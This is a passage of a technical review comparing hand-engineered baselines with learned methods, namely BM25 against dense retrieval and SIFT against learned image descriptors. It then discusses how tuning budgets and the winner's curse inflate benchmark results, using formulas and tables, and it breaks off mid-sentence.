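BM25, the standard hand-engineered method for text search, has no weights to learn, unlike the forecasting baselines, which learned theirs from past values. It is a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with a query, and it grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2021, most neural embedding models scored below BM25 on average on a benchmark that tested them on unfamiliar collections. Embedding models now lead on that benchmark by a wide margin, but BM25 still wins clearly on some others.

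### How BM25 scores a document

Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a widely used version of the formula. If no word occurs twice in the query $Q$, the score of document $D$ is

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,D}}{f_{t,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, and $f_{t,D}$ is how often $t$ occurs in $D$. The document has $|D|$ words, and the average document has $L$. The first factor is large for rare words. The second grows with each repetition of a word but never exceeds $k_1+1$, and it is smaller for long documents. Common default settings are $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$.

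Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents averaging 100 words each, and someone searches for "penguin diet". If 50 documents contain "penguin" and 500 contain "diet", the first factor is 5.28 for "penguin" and 2.94 for "diet".

| Document | Length | "penguin" | "diet" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 3 times | once | 5.28 × 1.46 + 2.94 × 1.00 = 10.7 |
| B | 200 words | once | 6 times | 5.28 × 0.84 + 2.94 × 1.57 = 9.1 |
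| C | 100 words | never | never | 0 |

B has more matches than A but ranks lower because B is long and most of its matches are for the more common word. C might be an article on what Antarctic seabirds eat. It could be the best answer of the three, but it shares no words with the query, so BM25 can't find it.

### Ranking by embeddings

Dense retrieval is meant to find documents like C. A neural network, usually a pretrained language model trained further on pairs of queries and relevant documents, turns every document into a single vector $x_D$ in advance. It then turns each query into a vector $E(Q)$, and the system ranks the documents by the inner product $\langle E(Q), x_D\rangle$. If training has led the network to place text about penguins' diets near text about seabirds' food, C can rank first.

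The usual score for a ranking is nDCG@10. When documents are judged only as relevant or not, each relevant document at rank $r$ in the top ten adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. On a scale of 0 to 100, a query with one relevant document scores 100 if that document comes first, 50 if it comes third and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

### BEIR: trained on one collection, tested on others

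Early papers on dense retrieval mostly trained and tested their models on the same dataset, where the models easily beat BM25. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this advantage carried over to other datasets. It assembled 18 datasets covering nine tasks, such as fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions, and ran ten systems on them without further training. Most of the systems had been trained on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries with over half a million training pairs.

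| System | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Average on the 18 other datasets, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.8 | – |
| DeepCT (BM25 with learned word weights) | 29.6 | −27.9% |
| DPR (dense, not trained on MS MARCO) | 17.7 | −47.7% |
| ANCE (dense) | 38.8 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B (dense) | 40.8 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT (one vector per word or word piece) | 40.1 | +2.5% |
| BM25, then a neural network reorders the top 100 | 41.3 | +11% |

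TAS-B beat BM25 by 18 points on MS MARCO but beat it on only 8 of the 18 other datasets. Dense models did worst where the subject or task differed most from their training data, as in biomedical search and argument retrieval. BM25 has an advantage there because it counts words anew in each collection, so a rare technical term gets a high weight. DeepCT's results support this explanation. DeepCT keeps the BM25 formula but replaces the word counts with weights learned on MS MARCO. Those weights improved results on MS MARCO but worsened them on almost every other dataset.

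Some of BM25's success came from the way people had labelled the data. Nobody can judge every document for every query, so annotators usually judge only what existing search systems find, and the benchmark counts everything else as irrelevant. Many of those systems match words. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the pandemic, annotators had never seen 6.4% of BM25's top ten results, compared with 14.4% of ANCE's and 31.8% of TAS-B's. Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents themselves, without knowing which system had found them. BM25's score rose from 65.6 to 66.8, while the score of ANCE, a dense model, rose from 65.4 to 73.5. They did this for only one dataset, but several others in BEIR had the same kind of labelling.

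The neural models also processed less text, because their input was limited to the first 512 word pieces of each document. This probably mattered most for news articles, which averaged 635 words in one of the datasets.

### Where embedding models stand on BEIR now

Embedding models have since overtaken BM25 on BEIR. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) lists averages of 55.2 to 62.8 for six leading models. BM25 averaged 42.5 in tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues. The averages may not cover exactly the same datasets, but that would not explain a gap of up to 20 points.

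It is harder to say how much of the gap reflects better search in unfamiliar collections, which BEIR originally measured. Several of its datasets come with training data, and Weller and colleagues note that researchers have often described embedding models as overfitted to BEIR. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) reports that recent small models average between 55.9 and 61.4 on a decontaminated version, which excludes material that also appears in training data. These results don't include a BM25 score, and removing material can make a dataset easier or harder, so they don't show how much of the lead would remain.

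### How many dimensions a search needs

Weller and colleagues argue that single-vector search has a limit that better training cannot remove. In a collection of $n$ documents, vectors with too few dimensions cannot be arranged so that every possible set of $k$ documents has a query that returns exactly that set.

Their proof gives all vectors length 1 and requires a safety margin: each document in the wanted set $S$ must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than each document outside it. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $i$ is in $S$ but not in $T$, and some document $j$ is in $T$ but not in $S$. The margin then requires

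$$\langle u_S, x_i-x_j\rangle \ge 2\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \langle u_T, x_j-x_i\rangle \ge 2\gamma.$$

Adding the two gives $\langle u_S-u_T,\,x_i-x_j\rangle\ge 4\gamma$. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, comparing volumes gives

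$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs of documents, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings researchers use have around 4,096 dimensions, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000.

The figures for large sets overstate the problem. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the best possible margin for sets of size $k$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions there are. For sets of 100, this is 0.05, so no embedding could reach the margin of 0.1. With a margin of 0.05, the bound falls from 425 dimensions to 335. They also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the size of the collection,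 is enough to get close to the best margin. The requirement grows quickly with the size of the sets but very slowly with the size of the collection, which helps explain why dense retrieval works on millions of documents.

### LIMIT: simple questions that embeddings fail

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct documents, both drawn from the same set of 46, and nearly every possible pair from that set answers a query. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

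The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 or the top 2 results.

| Model | BEIR average | LIMIT, top 100 | Small LIMIT, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.5 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 56.4 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 57.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | 62.7 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 57.1 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
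| Qwen3 Embed | 62.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 55.2 | 3.3 | 19.4 |

Qwen3 Embed has the highest BEIR average in the table and finds fewer than one in twenty of the relevant documents on LIMIT.

The dimension bound does not explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues removed the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair of 46 documents. The models in the table have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

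Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept a model's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT (a benchmark of questions that need reasoning), these vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly, but its recall was only 6.8% on new queries whose answers came from the same 46 documents. A fine-tuned ColBERT-style model, which can match individual words, reached 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues used a single training recipe, so a better one might narrow the gap.

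Single vectors may still be unable to handle some search tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs a family of tasks for which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions while sets of vectors stay at a manageable size. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning improved single-vector models only marginally but multi-vector models substantially.

LIMIT also suits BM25 unusually well. Each query names something to like, and the two relevant documents contain the same words. While cleaning the list of things to like, Weller and colleagues checked BM25's worst failures to make sure that no two items overlapped. This keeps the labels correct but also removes cases that would confuse a method based on matching words.

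They tested this advantage by replacing the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Every model got worse, but BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embed, and BM25 now ranked below most of the single-vector models. The relevant pairs, models and metric stayed the same, so the new wording alone changed the ranking.

### BRIGHT: when the answer uses different words

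Real questions can also share few words with their answers. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 queries whose relevant documents take reasoning to identify. Over half are posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and a document counts as relevant to one of these if an accepted or popular answer linked to it and all the annotators agreed that it helps. The others are coding and mathematics problems, whose relevant documents include solved problems that use the same algorithm or theorem. For the StackExchange queries, the annotators also added web pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question, so matching keywords can easily lead to the wrong page.

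BM25 averaged an nDCG@10 of 14.5 in the original tests. The best of the 12 embedding models scored 22.5, and BGE, a popular smaller model, scored 13.7. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led a major leaderboard at the time with 59.0 on BEIR, scored 18.3. General-purpose embeddings therefore had a modest advantage over word matching or none at all.

Models trained specifically for such questions do much better. In the tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, Diver-Retriever-4B scored 29.1 and Reason-Embed-4B scored 36.9. Both were among the top three on the BRIGHT leaderboard in February 2026. When a large language model reordered Reason-Embed's top 100 results, the score rose to 40.3.

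Even on BRIGHT, the choice of BM25 version affects the comparison. The original tests used a variant that also limits the weight of repeated words in the query, which matters when the query is a StackExchange post hundreds of words long. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that this variant scores 14.8 and ordinary BM25 scores 13.7. BGE scored 13.8 in their tests, so it roughly matches ordinary BM25 but trails the variant. On BEIR, where queries are mostly short, the variant lowers BM25's average from 42.5 to 40.9.

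BM25 scores low on BRIGHT partly because of the queries. Su and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason about each question and draft an answer, then used that text as the query. With these queries, BM25 improved more than any embedding model and came first, because GPT-4 had supplied words likely to appear in the relevant documents. This supports using BM25 inside a larger system, but the system as a whole is no longer hand-engineered.

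### How the test collection decides the winner

Audits have found weak baselines in many retrieval papers, but whether even a well-run BM25 beats dense models depends on the documents. In *Bekko Embedding* (2026), every dense model beat BM25 on small samples of BEIR, where most texts are short. BM25 beat every dense model on two collections of long documents, scoring 82.2 against the best dense model's 70.6 on one and 74.0 against 68.1 on the other. Exact word matching has an advantage in finding one passage in a long document, and some of the dense models also cut off long inputs.

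Individual documents can differ just as much. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared BM25 with five embedding models on four Indian regulatory documents, using several ways of extracting and dividing the text. Three of the models beat BM25 in 72% to 86% of the combinations. But the embeddings did better on only two of the documents. BM25 did better on the other two, so the average would mislead someone searching either of those.

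In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, BM25 beat dense retrieval on about a quarter of the queries in one set and a fifth in another. Picking the better ranking for each query would have raised nDCG@10 by about 9 points over dense retrieval alone. But none of the classifiers or language models tested could predict better than chance which queries BM25 would win.

Merging the two rankings avoids having to choose between them, but it doesn't always help. On BRIGHT, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues raised BGE's score from 13.8 to 17.7 by combining it with BM25, higher than either method scored alone. Combining Reason-Embed with BM25 lowered the average from 36.9 to 35.9, although scores rose on three of the twelve datasets. The largest gain by far was on questions about Pony, a rare programming language, where the score rose from 12.0 to 25.6, probably because exact names from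 the code matter there.

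## Matching photographs: SIFT against learned image descriptors

When software compares two photographs to work out where the cameras stood, computing the representation is one of several steps. The other steps have their own settings, and settings that suit one representation can ruin the results of another. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the whole pipeline separately for each method.

The standard hand-engineered method is the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which David Lowe introduced in 1999. In 2020, a carefully tuned version performed nearly as well as the best learned descriptors. Newer networks perform much better than SIFT on most photographs, but SIFT still does well on some aerial images.

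### How SIFT finds and describes points

SIFT first looks for points that it could find again in another photograph of the same scene. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next:

$$D(x,y,\sigma)=L(x,y,k\sigma)-L(x,y,\sigma).$$

Here $L(x,y,\sigma)$ is the brightness at position $(x,y)$ after a blur of width $\sigma$, and $k$ is a constant a little above 1. $D$ is far from zero at the centre of a bright or dark blob whose size corresponds to the blur. SIFT compares each point with its 26 neighbours, 8 in the same layer and 9 in each adjacent layer, and keeps the point if its $D$ is the highest or the lowest. Each kept point therefore has a size as well as a position. If the camera moves closer and a blob doubles in size, SIFT finds it again at twice the blur.

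SIFT describes the region around a point using gradients, which measure how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. It finds the dominant gradient direction and rotates the region to a standard orientation. It then divides the region into a 4 × 4 grid and adds up the gradient strengths in eight directions within each cell. This gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which SIFT scales to a vector of length 1. Adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient, but scaling the vector cancels this effect.

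A variant called RootSIFT divides the 128 numbers in a SIFT descriptor by their sum and takes the square root of each. The square root turns 0.16 and 0.01 into 0.4 and 0.1, so a few strong edges dominate the comparison less. Learned descriptors such as HardNet replace SIFT's gradient histograms with a network trained to give similar vectors to image patches that show the same physical point. Many of them still use the points that SIFT finds.

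### From matched points to a camera position

For each descriptor in the first photograph, the software finds the closest one in the second. Many of these matches are wrong because the point may be hidden in the second photograph or look like several others. Lowe's ratio test keeps a match only if $d_1/d_2 < r$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the closest and second-closest descriptors. With $r=0.85$, distances of 0.30 and 0.50 pass, but 0.30 and 0.32 fail. A match for one window in a row of identical windows will usually fail because the two distances are nearly equal.

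The next step uses geometry. If nothing in the scene moves, a point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. A 3 × 3 matrix $F$ describes all these lines through the equation

$$x'^\top F x = 0,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the point's coordinates in the two photographs, each with a 1 appended. Seven correct matches are enough to compute $F$. An algorithm called RANSAC picks seven matches at random, computes $F$, and counts how many matches lie within $\eta$ pixels of their lines. It repeats this many times and keeps the $F$ with the most support. Together with the cameras' internal geometry, such as their focal lengths, $F$ gives the rotation between the cameras and the direction from one to the other, but not the distance.

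If 35% of the matches are correct, the chance that all seven matches in a RANSAC sample are correct is $0.35^7$, or about 1 in 1,550. RANSAC therefore has a 53% chance of drawing no fully correct sample in 1,000 attempts. If only 10% of the matches are correct, it draws one on average once in 10 million attempts. A poor match filter or too few attempts can therefore make a good descriptor look bad.

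### Why scores on isolated patches can mislead

Early comparisons on whole images contradicted one another, with some papers ranking the descriptor BRISK above SIFT and others ranking it below on the same benchmark. *HPatches* (Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, 2017) traced such conflicts to choices that papers often left unreported, such as the size of the region around each point. Enlarging that region from 4 to 20 times the detected size raised SIFT's matching score on one image pair from 0.68 to 0.87.

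HPatches gave every descriptor the same ready-cut patches, taken from 116 image sequences, so differences in how patches were selected and cut could not affect the comparison. Learned descriptors came first at verification, which means deciding whether two patches show the same point. But a normalised RootSIFT came second both at finding a patch's counterpart in another image and at finding it in a large collection. The normalisation was fitted partly to the benchmark's own patches, though the learned descriptors got the same treatment. Even a descriptor containing only the mean and standard deviation of a patch's brightness did well at verification, but it failed completely at the other two tasks.

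Finding a patch's counterpart is harder than judging whether two patches match, because the correct patch has to match more closely than every other patch in the image. Suppose a descriptor ranks a true pair above a random false pair 99% of the time (an AUROC of 99%). In an image with 1,300 patches, about 13 wrong ones will rank above the right one.

Patch scores also don't measure how precisely a method locates its points. A network that places points a few pixels off scores no worse on ready-cut patches, but the camera positions computed from those points will be less accurate.

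### Tuning each pipeline separately

In *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020) scored methods by the accuracy of the final camera pose (position and orientation). They used tourist photographs of 25 landmarks, two for tuning, nine for testing and the rest for training. They computed reference poses from all the available photographs of a landmark, often thousands, and tested each method on only two photographs (stereo) or on 5 to 25 (multiview).

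The reference poses came from software that uses SIFT, which could have favoured SIFT. Jin and colleagues checked this by reconstructing one landmark with HardNet and with R2D2, a network that finds and describes points. The median change in pose was under 0.1 degrees, too small to matter for the scores.

They gave every version of RANSAC a similar time budget, chose $\eta$ for each pairing of descriptor and RANSAC version, and then chose $r$ for each descriptor and task. With one version of RANSAC, the best $\eta$ was 0.5 pixels for SIFT and 2 pixels for D2-Net, another network that finds and describes points. The best $r$ for stereo was 0.85 for SIFT and 0.90 for HardNet, while D2-Net did best with no ratio test. Using the same $\eta$ or $r$ for every method would have favoured some methods over others.

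With the settings recommended by the popular software library OpenCV, SIFT scored 36.4% on the two tuning landmarks, 29% below its tuned result. OpenCV also stopped RANSAC after 1,000 attempts, and raising that limit improved accuracy by 10% to 15%.

The table gives test results after tuning. The score is the percentage of image pairs with an angular error below a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to 10 degrees.

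| Method | Stereo, up to 8,000 points | Multiview, up to 8,000 points | Stereo, up to 2,048 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 45.8 | 62.6 | 28.8 |
| RootSIFT | 49.3 | 67.7 | 31.5 |
| HardNet on SIFT's points | 55.4 | 71.0 | 40.3 |
| SOSNet on SIFT's points | 55.9 | 70.2 | 39.8 |
| HardNet on learned points (Key.Net) | 49.9 | 64.8 | 41.4 |
| R2D2 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| D2-Net (multi-scale) | 25.1 | 47.5 | 18.1 |

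With 8,000 keypoints, the best learned descriptors beat RootSIFT by about six points on stereo and three on multiview. With plain SIFT as the baseline, the stereo lead would have been about ten points. The networks that led on stereo kept SIFT's keypoints and replaced only its descriptors. With 2,048 keypoints, learned methods had a much larger advantage, presumably because each keypoint matters more when there are fewer.

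Jin and colleagues contrast these gaps with earlier patch tests, in which learned descriptors did up to 39 times better than SIFT, and attribute the difference to proper tuning. Tuning can explain only part of it, because pose accuracy cannot exceed 100% and so no method could beat RootSIFT's 49.3% by a factor of 39.

Intermediate measures predicted pose accuracy poorly here too. On the tuning landmarks, RANSAC accepted 53% of R2D2's matches and 40% of RootSIFT's, but RootSIFT gave more accurate poses. The effect of a component also depended on the features it was used with. A learned match filter trained on SIFT's matches raised SIFT's multiview score by 9% but lowered R2D2's stereo score by 29%. A faster, approximate search for the closest descriptor lowered RootSIFT's score by 1%, HardNet's by 6% and D2-Net's by 18%.

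### Networks that take over more of the pipeline

Most newer networks do more than describe points. LightGlue uses all the points in both photographs together to determine which ones match. RoMa finds a match for every pixel it can. MASt3R predicts the 3D position of each pixel and matches those, and Reloc3R outputs the relative pose directly.

*Deep Learning Reforms Image Matching* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, compared these approaches with SIFT. Its scores for MegaDepth (outdoor landmarks) and ScanNet (indoor scenes) are calculated like those of Jin and colleagues, but with thresholds up to 5 degrees. The scores for PhotoTourism, from a 2021 competition based on their benchmark, use thresholds up to 10 degrees.

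| Method | MegaDepth | ScanNet | PhotoTourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT, unfiltered matches | 3.4 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| SIFT with a learned match filter (NCMNet+) | 41.8 | 9.3 | 31.6 |
| SuperPoint (learned points) with LightGlue | 50.5 | 14.8 | 38.7 |
| RoMa | 62.8 | 26.0 | 67.3 |
| MASt3R | 45.4 | 31.7 | 62.6 |
| Reloc3R | 48.9 | 33.6 | 66.8 |

The first row is a very weak baseline because it passes every closest match to RANSAC without a ratio test. In the survey, keeping only matches that are closest in both directions raised SuperPoint's score on MegaDepth from 13.4 to 30.4, but the pose tests have no SIFT row with this filter.

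Jin and colleagues' tuned RootSIFT scored 31.5 with the same limit of 2,048 keypoints and no learned filter, about the same as SIFT with NCMNet+ on PhotoTourism. This comparison is rough because the test photographs may differ, but it suggests that a well-tuned SIFT would be much closer to LightGlue than it is in the first row, though still far behind RoMa. Even with 8,000 keypoints, RootSIFT's score of 49.3 is 18 points below RoMa's.

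SIFT also lost more accuracy than RoMa when the lighting changed. The survey tested how often each method could find the camera's position to within 25 centimetres and its orientation to within 2 degrees for phone photographs of Aachen, using reference photographs taken by day. With matches filtered in both directions, SIFT succeeded on 79.1% of daytime photographs and RoMa on 88.1%. At night, SIFT fell to 24.6% and RoMa to 71.7%. SIFT can cancel a uniform change in brightness, but street lamps change which edges are visible and how strong they are.

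Strong baselines matter just as much when both methods use networks. *What Do Learned 3D Models Add to Localization from Posed References?* (2026) compared VGGT, a network that predicts camera poses directly, with learned matching followed by a conventional geometric calculation. Against matching with SuperPoint and LightGlue, given two reference photographs, VGGT led on four of five test sets, by up to 33.3 percentage points. Against the newer matcher from *LoMa* (2026), VGGT led on only one, and with four reference photographs it lost on all five. So a network can replace hand-engineered descriptors without replacing the hand-designed geometry.

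### Where SIFT remains competitive

The best recent results for SIFT come from drone images. In *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization*, Fonod and Geroliminis (2026) tested ten pipelines on high-resolution images of road intersections, taken from about 150 metres up. They distorted each image in a known way and measured how accurately each pipeline recovered the distortion. They gave every pipeline the same image resolution and, where possible, the same limit on points, and tuned the pipelines on different sites from those in the test.

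Four hand-engineered methods, AKAZE, RootSIFT, SIFT and BRISK, outperformed all five learned pipelines, three of which used LightGlue. The test did not include RoMa or SuperPoint. It was also easier in some ways than matching tourist photographs, because both images came from the same frame, so they showed the same objects from essentially the same viewpoint. That may be why retuning the match filter added at most 0.6 percentage points in this test.

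*Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski, 2026) included RoMa in a comparison of methods for reconstructing the paths of simulated drone flights over three cities from a downward-facing camera. RoMa gave the most accurate paths and SIFT came second, ahead of MASt3R and of SuperPoint with either of two learned matchers. SuperPoint's matches often failed when the drone turned by more than 45 degrees, whereas SIFT rotates every region to a standard orientation. Jin and colleagues had turned their photographs upright, so this weakness did not lower the networks' scores in their test.

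In the drone tests, MASt3R received images shrunk from 1920 × 1080 to 512 × 288 pixels, which probably reduced its accuracy. SIFT produced up to 32,000 matches per image pair, compared with fewer than 6,000 for SuperPoint, so part of SIFT's lead may come from having more points.

Learned matchers can also do badly on scenes unlike their training data. Across the 12 varied datasets in *GIM* (2024), RootSIFT averaged a score of 31.8, while a version of the matcher SuperGlue trained on indoor scenes averaged 21.6. Training on internet videos, the paper's remedy, substantially improved all three architectures it tried.

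The evidence is less clear on whether SIFT's descriptor can still beat a learned one on ordinary photographs. Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026), in *PySIFT*, report that SIFT descriptors averaged over several region sizes beat HardNet on every accuracy measure across four benchmarks. Jin and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary SIFT after tuning each method separately. The averaging may explain some of the difference, but Sivakumar and colleagues were also testing their own SIFT software. They recommend combining SIFT with LightGlue where matching needs more context. *Understanding and Optimizing Attention-Based Sparse Matching for Diverse Local Features* (2026) keeps SIFT's points but replaces its descriptors with learned ones. With these, its version of LightGlue outperformed the official one for SIFT.

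## How much tuning, selection and unequal inputs can shift a result

SIFT scored 29% lower with the settings recommended by a popular software library than with tuned settings. An automated search raised the score of one small EEG network by 18 points. A short calculation shows more generally how large a lead one method can gain over another just from having more tries.

### The best of n tries

Suppose that a researcher picks a model's settings at random, trains the model and records its score. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one try scores at most $v$. The best of $n$ independent tries scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(v)^n$. If $f$ is the density of the scores, the expected best score is

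$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\int v\,\mathrm{d}F(v)^n=\int v\;n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)\,\mathrm{d}v .$$

If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\mu+c_n\,\sigma,\qquad c_n=\int z\;n\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\varphi(z)\,\mathrm{d}z,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard bell curve. The constant $c_n$ is 0 for one try, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50.

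Suppose two equally good methods have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one reports the best of 50 tries and the other gets a single try, the expected gap is about 2.25 standard deviations, or 4.5 points. The method with one try comes out ahead only if its score is the highest of all 51, which has a 1 in 51 chance.

Most of the expected 4.5-point gap between 50 tries and one comes from the first ten tries, which give a lead of 3.1 points. A method with 50 tries therefore leads a method with 10 by only 1.4 points. The gap also depends on how scores are distributed, because real scores have a ceiling. If scores with the same standard deviation were spread evenly over a fixed range, the gap between 50 tries and one would be 3.3 points.

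### What carries over to new data

Some settings really are better than others, while some only look better on the validation data. Write the score of configuration $i$ as $V_i=q_i+e_i$, where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ is noise with an average of zero. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the configuration with the highest score has an expected true quality of

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;c_n\,\sigma,\qquad \sigma^2=\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2 .$$

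The noise in new test data is independent of the earlier noise and averages zero, so this is also the expected score on that data, and the rest of the gain disappears.

In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1.6 points and noise has a standard deviation of 1.2. True differences then make up 64% of the variance.

| Tries | Expected lead over one try | Part that carries over | Part that disappears |
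|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Fresh test data would therefore remove 1.6 points of the 4.5-point lead. The remaining 2.9 points are a real advantage of the chosen model, but they aren't evidence that its method is better, because the other method would have gained as much from 50 tries. Removing them requires giving both methods a comparable number of tries.

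The noise comes partly from random starting weights and partly from the limited number of validation examples. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Configurations scored on the same examples share some of this error, because a hard example lowers all their scores, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. When researchers make a selection using the same data that provide the final score, as Guo and Ding did with training epochs, the published score includes the winner's gain from noise, which should disappear on new data.

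### Scores as a function of budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argued that papers should report the expected best score for a range of budgets. Earlier researchers had estimated it by resampling their recorded scores many times, and Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with a direct formula. A researcher who has tried $N$ random configurations already has what the calculation needs. With the recorded scores in ascending order, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(N)}$, the estimate of the expected best of $n$ tries is

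$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

Plotting this for every $n$ up to $N$ shows how much each method depends on tuning, and takes no further training.

One comparison of hand-engineered and pretrained features used the task of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression on word counts had the higher expected accuracy when each model got fewer than about 10 tuning trials. With more trials, a convolutional network on pretrained word vectors was ahead, and after 50 trials each, the best scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression. A paper could therefore have truthfully reported either model as the winner, depending on how many trials it ran.

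The budget also changed the ranking of frozen and fine-tuned models. On a simpler sentiment task, Dodge and colleagues compared GloVe, an older set of word vectors, with ELMo, a pretrained network whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. GloVe alone was best with less than two hours of training time. Frozen ELMo was better with between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo was better with ten days.

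They also estimated how much tuning lay behind published scores. One paper had introduced a graph-based model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared it with a word-overlap baseline. The baseline's reported score was about what they would expect from trying 2 randomly chosen settings, while the new model's score corresponded to about 20. With larger budgets, all the models did substantially better than the paper had reported. Readers can seldom check how much tuning was done. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% the ranges searched.

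The original estimate is slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that this is because it draws the $n$ scores with replacement, so the same score can count twice. Suppose three tries scored 70, 72 and 77. The original formula puts the expected best of two at 74.6. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs removes the bias and gives 75.3. The error can reverse a result. In a simulation with 25 recorded scores, the original estimate ranked a simple network above a better recurrent one at budgets of 20 to 25 tries. Tang and colleagues also found that bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by 20 tries. These curves are therefore least reliable at budgets close to the number of tries the researcher ran.

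### The winner's curse

The winner of a comparison tends to look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It affects leaderboards even if nobody tunes anything, because they rank competing models on a limited set of tasks, and the top score is likely to include some luck.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selecting the top scorer inflates the winning score on language model leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 programming tasks, the two leaders each scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those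 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

If all 173 models were equally good and their errors independent, the best-of-$n$ formula would give an inflation of almost five points. The estimate is much lower because few models are close to the top and they tend to fail on the same tasks. The formula is therefore inaccurate when the candidates differ widely in quality.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. Inflation from the choice of tasks shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

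Tuning adds a second round of selection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied programs that search for the best prompt for a language model. They define the quantity of interest as

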